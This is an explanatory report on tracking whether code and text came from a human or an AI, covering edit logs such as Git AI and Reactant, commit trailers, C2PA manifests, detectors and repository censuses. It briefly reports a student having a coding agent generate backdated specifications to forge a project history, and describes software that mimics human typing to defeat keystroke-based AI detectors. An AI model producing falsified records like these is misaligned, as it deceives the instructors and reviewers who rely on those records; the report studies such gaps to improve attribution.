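# Tracking whether an action came from a human or an AI in mixed workflows

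## How human and AI contributions get mixed

Provenance is the history of where something came from and what has happened to it since. Attribution is the narrower task of assigning content or an action to a human, an AI system or both. For a long time the name on the account was usually enough for attribution, because the account's owner had nearly always typed the text or run the command. People now paste, edit and approve what AI systems produce, so much of the result has mixed authorship, meaning that both a human and an AI system contributed to it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an April 2026 statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. The figure is for one company, and "generates" and "approve" can each describe a wide range of practices.

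A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. An agent is an AI system that carries out steps itself, such as editing files, running commands or using websites, while a plain chatbot only returns text. Programmers keep their work in a version control system such as Git, which stores it as a series of commits, each a saved set of changes with an author's name on it. To get commits into a shared project, a developer or an agent opens a pull request, a proposal that someone reviews and then merges or closes.

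### Who produced it, who did it, who answers for it

"Who wrote this?" combines three questions. The first is production, or who composed the words or code. The second is execution, or who carried out the action, such as saving the file, running the command or pressing the publish button. The third is answerability, or who must explain the result and bear the consequences if it is wrong.

The person who wrote a change may not be the person who answers for it, even with no AI involved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes how a maintainer can take over another contributor's fix to a software project. The original commits keep the contributor's name, but the maintainer who submits them becomes answerable for the decision to include them. Agents separate the two roles further. An agent can write code and run commands, but Kainan and Hershman point out that once its session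 ends, there is no colleague left to question about the change, so someone else has to answer for it. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) collected eighteen policy documents from seven AI providers, and these generally hold the user accountable.

Farrag and Saber use a finer breakdown: authority (who may cause an event), execution (who performed it, and under which recorded identity), verification (who must check it), consequence (who is responsible under the contract) and record (what trace the event leaves). The recorded identity matters because an agent often acts through a person's account.

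The word "author" can mean whoever produced the work or whoever is answerable for it. GitHub uses the first meaning. According to its *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), every commit from its cloud-based Copilot agent names Copilot as author and the person who gave it the task as co-author. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) uses the second, treating the person who directs the work as the author, however much of the code an agent produced. The project follows NQA-1, a nuclear quality standard that requires someone other than the originator to verify the software. If the agent counted as the originator, the developer who directed it could pass as the independent checker of her own work. Both rules are sensible, but "author" may mean different things in different repositories.

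### The events that mix authorship

*How Developers Interact with AI* (2025) distinguishes 11 types of exchange between programmers and AI tools. For attribution, six kinds of event cover most cases in both writing and programming.

The smallest form of mixing is accepting a code suggestion. A completion appears as the developer types, and she presses a key to insert it into the file. The model produced the text, but the developer inserted it and is responsible for it. Because the tool responds to what she has already typed, a single line may contain text from both.

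When a writer pastes text from a chat window, the conversation that shows where the text came from stays in the browser, and the editor receives only the characters on the clipboard. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) presents Reactant, a system that stores each request a writer makes to an AI agent, together with the document before and after. Reactant records any change made outside the system as a manual edit, whether the writer typed it or pasted it.

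When a person edits AI text, the result is joint work, and the mix of contributions can keep changing long after the first draft. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) examined who later modified code that agents had written. Humans made 88.6% of the modifying commits where the agent had worked under human supervision, and 85.7% where the code came from Devin, a more autonomous agent. These figures depend on which commits count as human. When commits with a closing line crediting a coding agent as co-author were also counted as agent commits, the human share across all the agent code fell from 87.7% to 83.7%.

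AI systems also revise text that people wrote. According to United Nations University, two-thirds of the writing tasks that people bring to ChatGPT involve changing text they supplied, for instance by editing or translating it. In these cases the ideas and perhaps most of the words are the person's, and the AI system can contribute anything from a comma to a new line of argument. Xiao describes an author who drafts a paragraph, has AI proofread it, thinks about rewording it, asks AI to find a citation for it and finally shortens it with AI. Comparing versions afterwards does not reveal that sequence, or even how a single edit was made, because correcting a misspelt word can produce the same text as deleting it and writing a fresh one.

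A person who approves a proposed command contributes mainly to its execution. In the agent mode that *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) describes, GitHub Copilot picks the files to change and proposes edits and terminal commands for the user to accept. The agent writes the command and its software runs it, while the person gives permission and often supplies the account. The person's approval doesn't show whether they understood the command. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes a tradeoff in asking the developer questions, because each question interrupts them, but an agent that continues with a wrong assumption can create work to fix later. Farrag and Saber read GitHub's documentation as calling the permission prompt a key safety mechanism and then describing an autopilot mode without it. In that mode, the person contributes to execution only by granting permission once at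 the start.

When a person delegates a whole task, the agent handles both production and execution, while the person sets the goal and remains responsible for the result. Delegated work often includes more human contribution than it appears to. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined 3,940 merged pull requests from four coding agents. On average, agents wrote 78.8% of the commits in a request, and they wrote every commit in only 54.1% of the requests. People also contribute without writing code. *Agent or Human?* (2026) cites earlier research on agents' pull requests, which found that humans guided the agent or enforced project conventions more often than they edited the code directly.

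After a few hours of mixed work, even the people involved may lose track of who wrote what. Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed eight developers for *Choose Your Own Adventure* and found that they had trouble telling their own code from the assistant's. One wanted a tool that would show which sections were handwritten and which prompts had produced the rest. The developers disagreed about whether the code's origin should matter to a reviewer. One said it wouldn't matter to them as long as the code worked and looked good, while others thought the history would help them decide where to look for errors.

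### What a two-way label loses

A label with two values has to mark each of these cases as either "human" or "AI". Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, suggests describing AI's part in a text on several separate scales, or facets. Form, Generation and Evaluation are the core facets, and the others are for cases that need more detail.

| Facet | What it describes | Lowest level | Highest level |
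|---|---|---|---|
| Form (F0–F4) | Changes to an existing draft | No changes | New structure or order of argument |
| Generation (G0–G5) | How the text came into being | A person wrote all of it | A designed, multi-step AI pipeline |
| Evaluation (E0–E4) | Checking of the result | None | Independent or multi-stage validation |
| Intent (I0–I4) | Purpose of using AI | None or unspecified | Help with ideas and argument |
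| Control (C0–C4) | Who directed the work | A person, fully | A largely autonomous pipeline |
| Traceability (T0–T4) | How far others can reconstruct the process | No record | Independently verifiable record |

If an author publishes two paragraphs that a model wrote from equally detailed prompts, after reading the first in full and the second not at all, the first is G3 E3 in Xexéo's scheme and the second is G3 E0. With a two-way label, both are "AI". A paragraph that a person wrote and a model then reorganised is F4 G0, and neither "human" nor "AI" describes it well.

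The scheme's many possible combinations, 150 from the core facets alone and 18,750 from all six, are also its weakness. Xexéo warns that if authors cannot reliably tell neighbouring levels apart, the labels will look more rigorous than they are, and calls for tests of whether different people would label the same text alike. The proposal itself gives some cause for doubt, since Xexéo rates its text T3 for traceability in the worked example but T2 in an earlier section.

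The scheme is detailed, but it mostly covers production. It has no facet for who ran a command or published a page, and it addresses accountability with a standard sentence stating that the human author remains responsible.

### Provenance laundering and its reverse

Provenance laundering occurs when AI-made material passes as human-made after a change of place, form or account. For example, a person might paste text from a chat window, reword a model's paragraph, or let an agent work through their login. The term applies even if nobody meant to hide the AI's role.

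Jarmak notes that routine housekeeping, such as squashing several commits into one or copying a change elsewhere, can separate the label in a commit message from the code it describes. Labels in research data can also be unreliable. *Agent or Human?* reports that in AIDev, a dataset of pull requests, 5.0% of the 6,618 requests labeled "human" contained explicit agent identifiers. A search for identifiers would miss any requests that involved an agent but contained no identifier.

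People can also misremember which parts of mixed work came from an AI. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. Compared with work they had done entirely alone, the odds of naming an idea's source correctly were 95% lower when the idea came from the AI and the person wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the idea was the person's and the AI wrote the sentence. (A 95% drop in odds would take someone from 95% right to about 49% right.) Accuracy partly recovered when people used AI for both steps. The participants also overrated their own accuracy, so a sincere disclosure from memory may still be wrong.

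Developers can easily hide an agent's contribution on purpose by turning off or deleting the messages that credit it. In creative work, people have a clear motive to hide AI use. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, cites growing evidence that consumers strongly prefer human-made works and consider it deceptive not to disclose AI authorship.

The reverse error is crediting AI for human work. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* describes a March 2026 change to VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, that reportedly added the line "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits even when the developer hadn't used Copilot. Microsoft made the credit opt-in in version 1.119, but by then the line had entered other people's records. *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* is a request to remove it from a commit in a repository of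 3GPP, the mobile-network standards body.

Suspicion alone can have the same effect, without any faulty software. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated, although the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. *Agent or Human?* recounts the dispute and finds that the available evidence does not settle it. Writers face a similar problem when strangers run their articles through AI detectors and post the scores. The Reuters Institute reports that some writers now add typos on purpose to look human.

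### A running example

Suppose a developer saves a commit that adds 300 lines of code. Some came from an agent in her editor, some came from a chat in her browser, and she typed the rest. She also approves a database command that the agent proposed and publishes a 600-token release note.

| Item | Who produced it | Who put it in place or ran it |
|---|---|---|
| 160 lines | Agent | Agent |
| 30 lines | Agent, then developer | Agent, then developer |
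| 60 lines | Chat model | Developer, by pasting |
| 50 lines | Developer | Developer, by typing |
| Database command | Agent | Agent, with the developer's approval and under her account |
| Release note | Model (400 tokens), developer (200 tokens) | Developer, by publishing |

AI systems produced 220 of the commit's 300 lines outright, or 73%. Counting the 30 edited lines as AI work raises the figure to 250, or 83%. Labeling the whole commit "AI" would be wrong for the 50 lines the programmer typed, while "human" would be wrong for at least 220. Her colleagues will expect her to answer for all 300 lines, regardless of any legal responsibility she has.

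Five kinds of mechanism are meant to preserve or recover these facts. Records, such as edit logs, capture who made each change during the work. Labels are statements about AI use attached to a commit or a file. Watermarks are statistical patterns in a model's choice of words, which someone with a secret key could test for in the release note. Detectors estimate from the finished text or code alone whether an AI wrote it. Credentials give an agent its own identity, so a log can show whether the agent issued a database command or the developer typed it herself.

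## Recording who made each edit

An edit log records who made each change as it happens, so nobody has to guess from the finished text. But the log contains only what the recording software could capture.

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, records which lines of code came from AI agents. It began as a weekend project by a developer who wanted to know how much of their own code agents had written. Two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, had dashboards that counted the lines they inserted, but the totals never came close to the number of lines that GitHub showed the developer adding. A count made at insertion includes lines that the developer soon deletes. Git AI instead follows each line into a commit and through later changes to that commit.

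### From checkpoints to line ranges

Git AI does not judge whether code looks machine-written. It relies on hooks, small commands that an agent's software runs automatically before and after the agent uses a tool. The steps are:

1. Just before the agent edits a file, a hook creates a checkpoint, which captures everything that has changed since the previous one. Git AI assigns those changes to the human.
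2. The agent makes its edit.
3. A second hook creates another checkpoint, and Git AI assigns the new changes to the agent.
4. When the developer commits, Git AI reduces the checkpoints to a list of line ranges for each file, with the agent session that produced each range. It saves the list as a Git note, a piece of text that Git attaches to a commit without making it part of the commit.

The note also holds details of each session, including the agent, the model, the user and a link to the conversation. Git AI now runs its hooks around shell commands as well as file edits, so a file the agent generates by running a command also counts as the agent's.

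The line numbers in a note are correct only for the commit it belongs to, because later commits shift lines up and down. Git AI therefore uses "blame", Git's command for finding the commit that last changed each line. If line 80 of a file was line 42 when it was added, blame returns the original commit and the number 42, and Git AI checks whether that commit's note lists line 42 under an agent.

The method is weakest at the first checkpoint, which labels as human any change that no agent reported. These can include changes made between checkpoints by a code generator or an agent without hooks. The method would also, in principle, credit the developer's own lines to the agent if she saved them to the file between the two hooks.

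Git AI has since stopped treating everything left over as human. Git AI's *What is untracked code?* describes three categories: known AI code, which the hooks report; known human code, which a code editor extension observes; and untracked code, which is everything else. This is more accurate, but other programs can still lose the distinction between human and untracked code. For example, tracevault_core's *gitai.rs*, which reads Git AI's notes, counts an added line as human if the note doesn't list it.

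### Rebasing, squashing and reformatting

Git identifies each commit by a hash, a short code that it computes from the commit's contents and its place in the history. Git AI files its notes under these hashes, but when a developer rewrites history, Git creates new commits with new hashes. A rebase, for example, replays a series of commits on top of a newer version of the project, and a squash combines several commits into one. The code may be exactly the same afterward, but the new commits have no notes.

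Git AI rebuilds its attribution notes after a rebase or squash. For a rebase, it saves the attribution from the old branch, then goes through the new commits in order and matches their lines to the saved attribution, even where the developer reordered or adjusted code while resolving a conflict. For a squash, it merges the separate logs into one. The new note usually appears within a tenth of a second.

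Reformatting causes a different problem. A formatter changes only the layout of code, such as its indentation and line breaks, but a tool that compares files line by line will treat a re-indented line as new. An older version of Git AI's documentation included a warning that formatters could cause AI-written lines to be attributed to humans. According to Git AI's current support table, formatting no longer has this effect.

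According to the same table, attribution is still lost when a developer renames a file with Git's own command or rewrites a project's history in bulk. Squash-and-merge on GitHub or GitLab runs on that company's servers, not on the developer's machine, so the team has to install an extra component to carry the notes across.

Git AI's *Changelog* gives a better idea of what goes wrong than the support table, which describes what should happen. Several teams found that squashes, rebases and contributions from copied repositories had dropped notes or attached them wrongly. After Copilot's command-line tool, the Codex desktop app and Cursor changed or added names for their editing tools, Git AI silently stopped tracking the edits those tools made. It had also been counting lines between two AI edits as human. In very large repositories, with around 1,000 commits an hour, some users' notes never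 reached the server because too many people were uploading at once.

The developers have fixed these faults and now test the software with random sequences of history rewrites. But most of the faults removed AI labels and few added false ones, so an AI share calculated from such a log is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Agent Trace, a shared format

A log is more useful if other tools can read it. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), which the company published in January, proposes a common format for recording AI contributions to code. It describes how to write the data down and leaves the software to others. A record lists files, the conversations that contributed to each file and the line ranges that each conversation produced. Each range can have one of four contributor types:

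- **Human:** a developer wrote the code directly.
- **AI:** an AI system generated it.
- **Mixed:** a human edited AI output, or an AI system edited human code.
- **Unknown:** nobody can determine the origin.

Looking up a line works much as it does in Git AI. A tool uses blame to find the revision that last changed the line, then finds the range containing the line in that revision's record.

A range can also carry a content hash, a short code computed from its text. If a developer moves a block of code to another file, its hash stays the same, so a tool can recognise the block in its new place. This works only for exact copies, because renaming one variable changes the hash. Changing the indentation does too, unless the tool strips out the layout first.

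Cursor deliberately leaves open where tools store the records and how they handle rebases. The records can go in local files, Git notes, a database or anywhere else, and Cursor expects different projects to try different solutions for rebases. Rebases are less of a problem in Jujutsu, an alternative to Git, because a record can refer to a change ID that stays the same through a rebase.

How to record code generated by scripts is also unsettled. An agent can write a small program that writes the code, so the agent's editing tool never touches the final file. Cursor thinks this code should still count as the agent's and suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs, but each tool has to implement that comparison itself.

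The draft also doesn't require a record to name a revision, and the shortest valid example has none, so readers can't use blame to find that record unless the storage system supplies the link. The formal definition accepts only two-part version numbers such as "1.0", so a strict checker would reject the examples, which all use "0.1.0".

In late November 2026, Agent Trace was still a request for comments, at version 0.1.0. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, put it in the "Assess" category of its April technology review and saw early signs of adoption, with support from the coding tools Cline and OpenCode. con/serve's *Git AI* lists Cursor, Cognition, Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules as backers of Agent Trace. Thoughtworks counts Git AI as an implementation of the format, but con/serve says only that Git AI's approach is in line with it, and Git AI writes its notes in its own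 standard.

### The 300 lines in a log

Suppose the 300 lines of the developer's commit in the running example appear in the order of the table below. The agent works first, and Git AI assigns lines 1–190 to it. The developer then edits the last 30 of those lines, pastes 60 from the chat in her browser and types 50 herself, none of which triggers an agent's hook.

| Lines | What happened | Log with agent checkpoints only | Log that also records pastes |
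|---|---|---|---|
| 1–160 | Agent wrote them | AI | AI |
| 161–190 | Agent wrote them, developer edited them | Human or mixed | AI, then edited |
| 191–250 | Developer pasted them from a chat | Human | Pasted, source unknown |
| 251–300 | Developer typed them | Human | Typed |

The checkpoint log correctly labels 160 of the 220 lines that AI systems produced outright. Its coverage, the share of AI-made material correctly labeled as AI, is therefore 73%. Anyone relying on the log would think that AI wrote just over half of the commit and that the developer wrote the 60 pasted lines.

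This paste gap follows from the design, because a browser chat has no hook into the code editor and Git AI's makers refuse to log keystrokes. An editor extension closes the gap only if it distinguishes pasting from typing. If it counts everything that arrives through the editor window as human, the 60 lines change from human by default to "known human", which is worse. "Untracked" would be a better label, and the nearest equivalent in Agent Trace is "unknown".

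A record of the paste also leaves the source of the lines unknown, because the developer could have copied them from a manual, a colleague's message or another of her own files. Someone would have to match the lines to the chat to show that they came from an AI system.

The label "mixed" would fit the 30 edited lines whether the developer had renamed one variable in each line or rewritten nearly all of the code. It also doesn't show who wrote the code first, because Agent Trace uses the same label for human code that an AI system has edited. If a tool treats a block as a single range, one changed line can make the whole block "mixed", including lines that nobody edited.

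Some tools keep more detail. Git AI's notes record how many lines a person overrode in each session. whogitit, which also uses Git notes, stores a three-way comparison so that attribution survives when people modify AI code before committing it. The summaries that users see can be much cruder. One copy of Git AI's introductory page shows a commit as 6% human, 2% mixed and 92% AI, while another copy shows statistics for human and AI additions, with no mixed category.

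### Logging prose

Recording authorship by line range works badly for prose. Many programs store a whole paragraph as one line, so correcting a comma makes the entire paragraph look new. Tools for writers therefore have to record authorship by word or character.

Xiao's system Reactant stores each request to an AI agent and tracks individual words from one version of a document to the next. The writer puts an instruction, such as a request to proofread a paragraph, in the document beside the passage it concerns. After making the change, the agent submits a list of the words it added, deleted or transformed, with their positions. Reactant accepts the list only if applying those edits to the old text produces the new text. If the agent corrected "recieved" to "received", the record links the two spellings. A reader can later select a word and trace it back through earlier wordings to the request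 that introduced it.

Xiao calls these records verified, but the check shows only that the edits are consistent. It doesn't confirm the links between old and new wording, which the agent declares.

Xiao used Reactant to write the paper about it, and the recorded history of the introduction gives some idea of how much such a log leaves out. Of its 62 states, one was the starting text and 38 came from requests to an agent. The other 23, more than a third, were changes made outside Reactant, so the log contains no requests that explain them.

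The log was still useful in practice. Three researchers used Reactant for more than four months, and one of them found a puzzling passage in a paper written with a student. The researcher traced it through the history to a vague instruction, which had also caused the agent to change a second file. These accounts come from colleagues, and Xiao did not compare Reactant with ordinary writing tools.

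Another approach is to log what the person does while writing. According to Xiao, Grammarly Authorship separates typed, pasted and AI-assisted text in the applications it supports and can replay the writing process. Humanly records a writer's activity and use of AI in its own writing environment, then turns the session into a certificate. If the developer in the example had written her release note in a tool like this, it would have recorded the model's 400 tokens as pasted text or AI assistance.

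A writer could read the model's text on one screen and type it out on another, and the log would correctly record that she typed every character. Copying still leaves traces, because people who compose a text stop to think and go back to revise. *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (Crossley et al., 2024) describes a program trained to tell composed essays from transcribed ones, which was right 99% of the time.

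That figure is less reassuring when someone is trying to fool the system. In *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, Condrey (2026) studied software that types text with pauses drawn from recordings of real people, and found that it got past five timing-based classifiers almost every time. The two studies use different signals, since a full keystroke log also shows deletions and rewrites, but a program could imitate those too. Typing logs are good evidence when writers cooperate, but much weaker when they want to hide AI use.

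### How complete the records are in practice

Someone also has to switch a log on. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied a university course in which 18 pairs of students had a week to build an application with coding agents. The students had to save every agent session in the project's repository, and the assignment counted for 30% of their final grade.

The session records were about half complete. The researchers attributed 795 of the 1,051 commits in the 18 repositories to an agent, but only 48% of those fell within two hours of a recorded session. Three teams saved no sessions, and four saved only one each.

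The two-hour window is a rough test. It can include a commit from an unrecorded session that took place near a recorded one, and it can miss a commit that a student made long after the session ended. The students also had to export their sessions by hand. Software that records automatically should do better, so the 48% is better evidence about rules that depend on people remembering to save their sessions than about tools like Git AI.

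The students' own estimates couldn't fill the gap. Pinto and colleagues could compare the share of the code that 15 students claimed as their own with what those students had declared in their commits, and found almost no correlation (0.02). Eleven of the 15 had never declared writing or editing any code by hand, yet they typically credited themselves with a fifth of the code.

### Logs kept by the AI provider

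With a provider-side output log, the company that runs a model keeps a copy of everything the model produces and later compares suspect text with those copies. This could catch the developer's 60 pasted lines without any help from her editor, even if she had retyped them, because the provider would already have a copy.

People often reword what they copy, so the search has to find similar passages as well as identical ones. Krishna, Song and colleagues tested this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), using a store of 15 million model outputs. They paraphrased some of the outputs with software, then searched for the originals. The method detected 80% to 97% of the paraphrased texts, depending on the setting, while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written ones. It works because the search compares meaning, which a paraphrase usually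 preserves.

A 1% error rate would wrongly flag about ten of every thousand people who wrote their own text. Short texts are harder to attribute, since many people write the same few lines of standard code. The search also covers only one provider's outputs, so it would find nothing if the developer had used another company's chatbot or a model running on her own computer.

A search of the provider's stored outputs can also wrongly attribute revised text to the model. If a writer submits a page for proofreading and the model moves two commas, the provider stores the returned page as model output. A later search for the page would find a close match, although the writer wrote nearly every word. The provider could avoid this mistake by comparing the output with what the writer submitted, but then it would have to store the writer's text as well.

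That adds to an already high privacy risk. Model outputs can include medical advice, unpublished work and company code, and the provider would have to keep them for as long as it wanted to find matches. Customers who insist on immediate deletion can't be part of the system. The search service can also leak information, because someone who guesses a text's contents could use it to test whether a user had received that text from the model. Krishna and colleagues suggest that providers return only a yes or no and limit how many searches each person can make.

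### Who can change the record

One team in the student study forged its commit history. The assignment required students to write a dated specification before the code it described. On deadline day, a student asked an agent for specifications that appeared to go back to the project's first day, and the team then replaced the whole history. The original had 39 commits and no specifications, while the submitted version had 75 commits, 22 of which added specifications, three of them dated before the repository existed.

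Pinto and colleagues discovered this through GitHub's activity record, which showed a backup branch that the team had created and deleted, and two forced uploads, which overwrite the existing history. GitHub also still had the original commits. The researchers conclude that such rules need a source of truth outside the repository, and the same applies to edit logs.

| Record | Where it is | Who can alter it |
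|---|---|---|
| Git AI checkpoints | Developer's machine, until the commit | The developer, or an agent with access to her files |
| Git AI notes | Usually the repository | Anyone with permission to upload notes |
| Agent Trace records | Wherever the tool stores them | Whoever controls that storage |
| Reactant history | Author's project folder | The author, or an agent with access to the folder |
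| Online typing log | Writing platform | The platform's operator |
| Provider-side output log | AI provider's servers | The provider |
| Repository activity record | Hosting site | The hosting site |

Git has standard commands for editing and removing notes. A note isn't part of its commit, so changing the note doesn't change the commit's hash, and a colleague who looks only at the commit won't notice. An older copy of the repository might still have the original note.

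Records held by a company are harder for users to tamper with, but users then have to trust the company. Git AI set out to be neutral between the makers of coding agents, but its website now describes it as part of OpenAI, which makes Codex. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had hired Git AI's founders to help show that Codex is worth its cost. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has altered any results, and Git AI's code is open to inspection, but OpenAI now employs the people who built a tool for measuring Codex against its competitors.

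A digital signature can reveal tampering. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether the content has changed since. The "Signed-off-by" line that many projects ask for is not a digital signature. Morrison notes in *identity attributed commits*, a draft proposal for an internet standard, that this line contains whatever the committer types, while a signed commit is bound to a particular key.

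If the developer signs her commit, the signature shows that someone with access to her key signed exactly those 300 lines, but not who wrote them. It also doesn't cover a note that Git AI attaches afterwards. She could have the log signed too, which would reveal any later change to it, but the signature would still be valid if the log had already listed the 60 pasted lines as human.

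## Labels on commits and files

Without an edit log, a reader has to look for labels instead. A label applies to a whole commit, project folder or image file. Labels are easy to add and search for, but a label on a commit can't show which lines came from an AI system, and it isn't copied with those lines when someone reuses them elsewhere.

### Accounts, trailers and configuration files

Every Git commit has an author field with a name and an email address. Git takes both from the settings on the developer's machine and doesn't check that they are genuine. Some agents have their own name and address, which makes their commits easy to find. But an agent running on a developer's computer uses the developer's name unless someone has configured it differently.

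The hosting site then determines how the credit appears. GitHub's automatic release notes used to credit a change from its cloud-based agent to "@copilot" alone. Since June, they have credited the developer who asked for the change "with @copilot", according to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026).

A trailer is a structured line at the end of a commit message. Claude Code, for example, can add "Co-authored-by: Claude", followed by an Anthropic email address. The commit can then credit the agent while keeping the developer's name in the author field. Because the message is part of the commit, changing a trailer later produces a new commit with a new hash, unlike editing a Git note. But the developer can delete the trailer or type a false one before committing.

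Aider, an open-source coding agent, instead adds "(aider)" to the developer's name. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories for this and other traces. In the December 2024 version, it found 355 developers with the suffix, who had made 25,215 commits, whereas a search for Aider's configuration files would have turned up four.

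A configuration file such as CLAUDE.md, which holds standing instructions for Claude Code, labels a whole project. It shows that someone prepared the project for an agent, which is weaker evidence of agent use than a commit trailer. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude configuration files in 21,078 projects in their April 2026 data, and 63.6% of those projects also had at least one commit with a Claude account or message signature. In the others, people may have used the agent without leaving either signature, or never used it.

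Sometimes an AI instruction file in a repository doesn't show whether the people working on the project use AI. Parreira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution*, studied a design course at Cornell Tech whose instructors put Copilot instruction files in every student's repository in autumn 2025, before any student had decided whether to use Copilot.

### Signed metadata under the C2PA standard

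Images, videos and documents can carry a more elaborate label. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for signed metadata, which many products call Content Credentials. The metadata comes in a manifest, which has three main parts:

- The assertions are individual statements about the file, for example that a generative model created it or that someone cropped it. One assertion contains a hash of the file's content, which ties the manifest to that file.
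- The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each, and names the software that produced the manifest.
- The signature covers the claim and comes with a certificate that identifies the signer, usually the maker of the software or camera and not the person using it.

A program that checks the file goes through these parts in turn:

1. It uses the public key in the certificate to confirm that nobody has altered the claim since the signer signed it.
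2. It checks whether the certificate leads back to an authority on its list of trusted ones.
3. It recomputes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the one in the claim.
4. It recomputes the hash of the file's content and compares it with the one in the assertion.

The last step fails if someone has changed a single pixel. If every step succeeds, the signer made these statements about this exact file, though they could still be wrong, as with a signed edit log.

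Edits add to the history recorded in a file's manifests. Suppose a designer generates a picture with an AI model, then crops it in an image editor and adds a caption. The model's provider signs a manifest recording that a model created the picture. The image editor adds a second manifest, which lists the cropping and the caption as actions and the original picture as an "ingredient". The file keeps both manifests, so a reader can trace its history back from the newest.

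Recording each action suits mixed authorship better than a two-way label, because the model's steps and the designer's appear separately. But an action such as "edited", like the label "mixed" in Agent Trace, doesn't show how much changed. If a program that doesn't support the standard changes the picture and keeps the old manifest, the content hash no longer matches. If it saves a new file without the metadata, that file has no history.

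A screenshot has the same effect, because it is a new picture with no manifest. As a partial remedy, the standard lets a signer put an invisible watermark in the picture, or store a fingerprint of it, and keep a copy of the manifest online. Software can then use the watermark or fingerprint to find the missing manifest, if the signer set this up beforehand and enough of the picture survives.

Text is harder to label this way because copying a paragraph from a signed PDF doesn't copy the manifest. Recent versions of the standard can also store a manifest in plain text as invisible characters, but copying part of the text may leave those characters behind, and changing a word breaks the content hash. If the developer in the running example published her release note as a signed PDF, the manifest could record both her contribution and the model's, but a colleague who pasted the note into an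 email would send its 600 tokens without the manifest.

A valid manifest can even help with provenance laundering. If someone uses a camera that supports C2PA to photograph an AI-made picture on a screen, the new file gets a genuine manifest recording that a camera took it. Although this record is accurate, it misleads viewers about how the original picture was made.

| Label | Pasting the content elsewhere | Taking a screenshot | Re-saving or merging |
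|---|---|---|---|
| Author account | Lost, and the next commit names whoever makes it | Lost | A rebase keeps the author, but a squash may replace it |
| Commit trailer | Lost | Lost, unless the message is in the picture | Survives if the new commit keeps the old message |
| Configuration file | Lost | Lost | Stays in the project, even after people stop using the agent |
| C2PA manifest | Lost for most text | Lost, unless software can look it up | Lost or invalid if the program doesn't support the standard |

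### The census of 180 million repositories

Many studies of coding agents count the commits or pull requests that come from agent accounts. Khosravani and Mockus measured how many Claude Code commits this method misses. In their October 2025 data, a search for Anthropic's address in the author field found 28,154 commits. When they also searched commit messages for Claude's trailer and the line "Generated with Claude Code", the total rose to 850,157. The author search alone had found 3.3% of these. In the data for December 2025 to April 2026, it found 4.0% of 886,122 commits.

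These percentages are shares of labeled commits only, because the search couldn't find Claude Code's unlabeled commits. Including those would lower the accounts' share, while removing false message matches would raise it. When Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand, all 184 account matches were correct, but only 75% of the message matches in the October data were, across all the agents they checked. If a quarter of the message matches for Claude Code were also wrong, the accounts' share would be about 4.4%, so the conclusion would hardly change.

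Searching for labels is error-prone because each tool has its own wording. Replit, an online coding service, uses two phrases in its commit messages. A search for one matched four commits in the October data, and adding the other raised the total to 312,705. Searching author names for "Claude" also matches people with that name.

Where researchers look for labels matters as much as the wording. AIDev, a dataset of pull requests, lists 814,522 from OpenAI's Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits. A search of commits identified 37 of the 84,704 repositories with a Codex pull request. Claude Code shows the opposite pattern, with 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the difference to how the work reaches a project. Codex usually works in the cloud and opens a pull request, which the project then squashes into a single commit without the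 agent's name. Claude Code commits directly.

A ranking of agents by labeled commits therefore largely reflects how they label and merge their work. Labeling can also skew studies of code quality. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,600 commits whose accounts, names, addresses or trailers pointed to an AI tool. It found traces of 29 tools and explicitly excludes AI use that left no trace. If people or tools label some kinds of work more often than others, the results may not apply to AI-written code in general.

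Labeling whole commits can also attribute a person's mistakes to the AI. Liu and colleagues count a fault as introduced by the AI if it first appears on a line that a labeled commit changed. If the developer's 300-line commit carried a trailer, this method would count any mistake in the 50 lines she typed herself as the agent's.

### A project in which models wrote everything

None of these searches can measure coverage, because nobody knows how many unlabeled commits came from AI systems. Measuring it requires knowing the true origin of every commit. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project where this is possible. The project used agents to translate a long proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

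The work took place between March and June 2026 and produced 2,778 commits. People set the goals, decided what to do when the formal version disagreed with the published proof, and checked the final theorem. Language models generated all the Lean code and, according to Lu and colleagues, every commit. An audit in the paper's appendix shows how Git recorded them:

| What the commit shows | Commits | Share |
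|---|---|---|
| An agent's account as author | 464 | 16.7% |
| A person's account as author, with an agent trailer | 324 | 11.7% |
| A person's account as author, with no agent trailer | 1,990 | 71.6% |

Coverage was therefore 28.4% (788 of 2,778 commits). People made none of the project's commits, but a researcher who looked only at the author field would have credited them with 83.3%.

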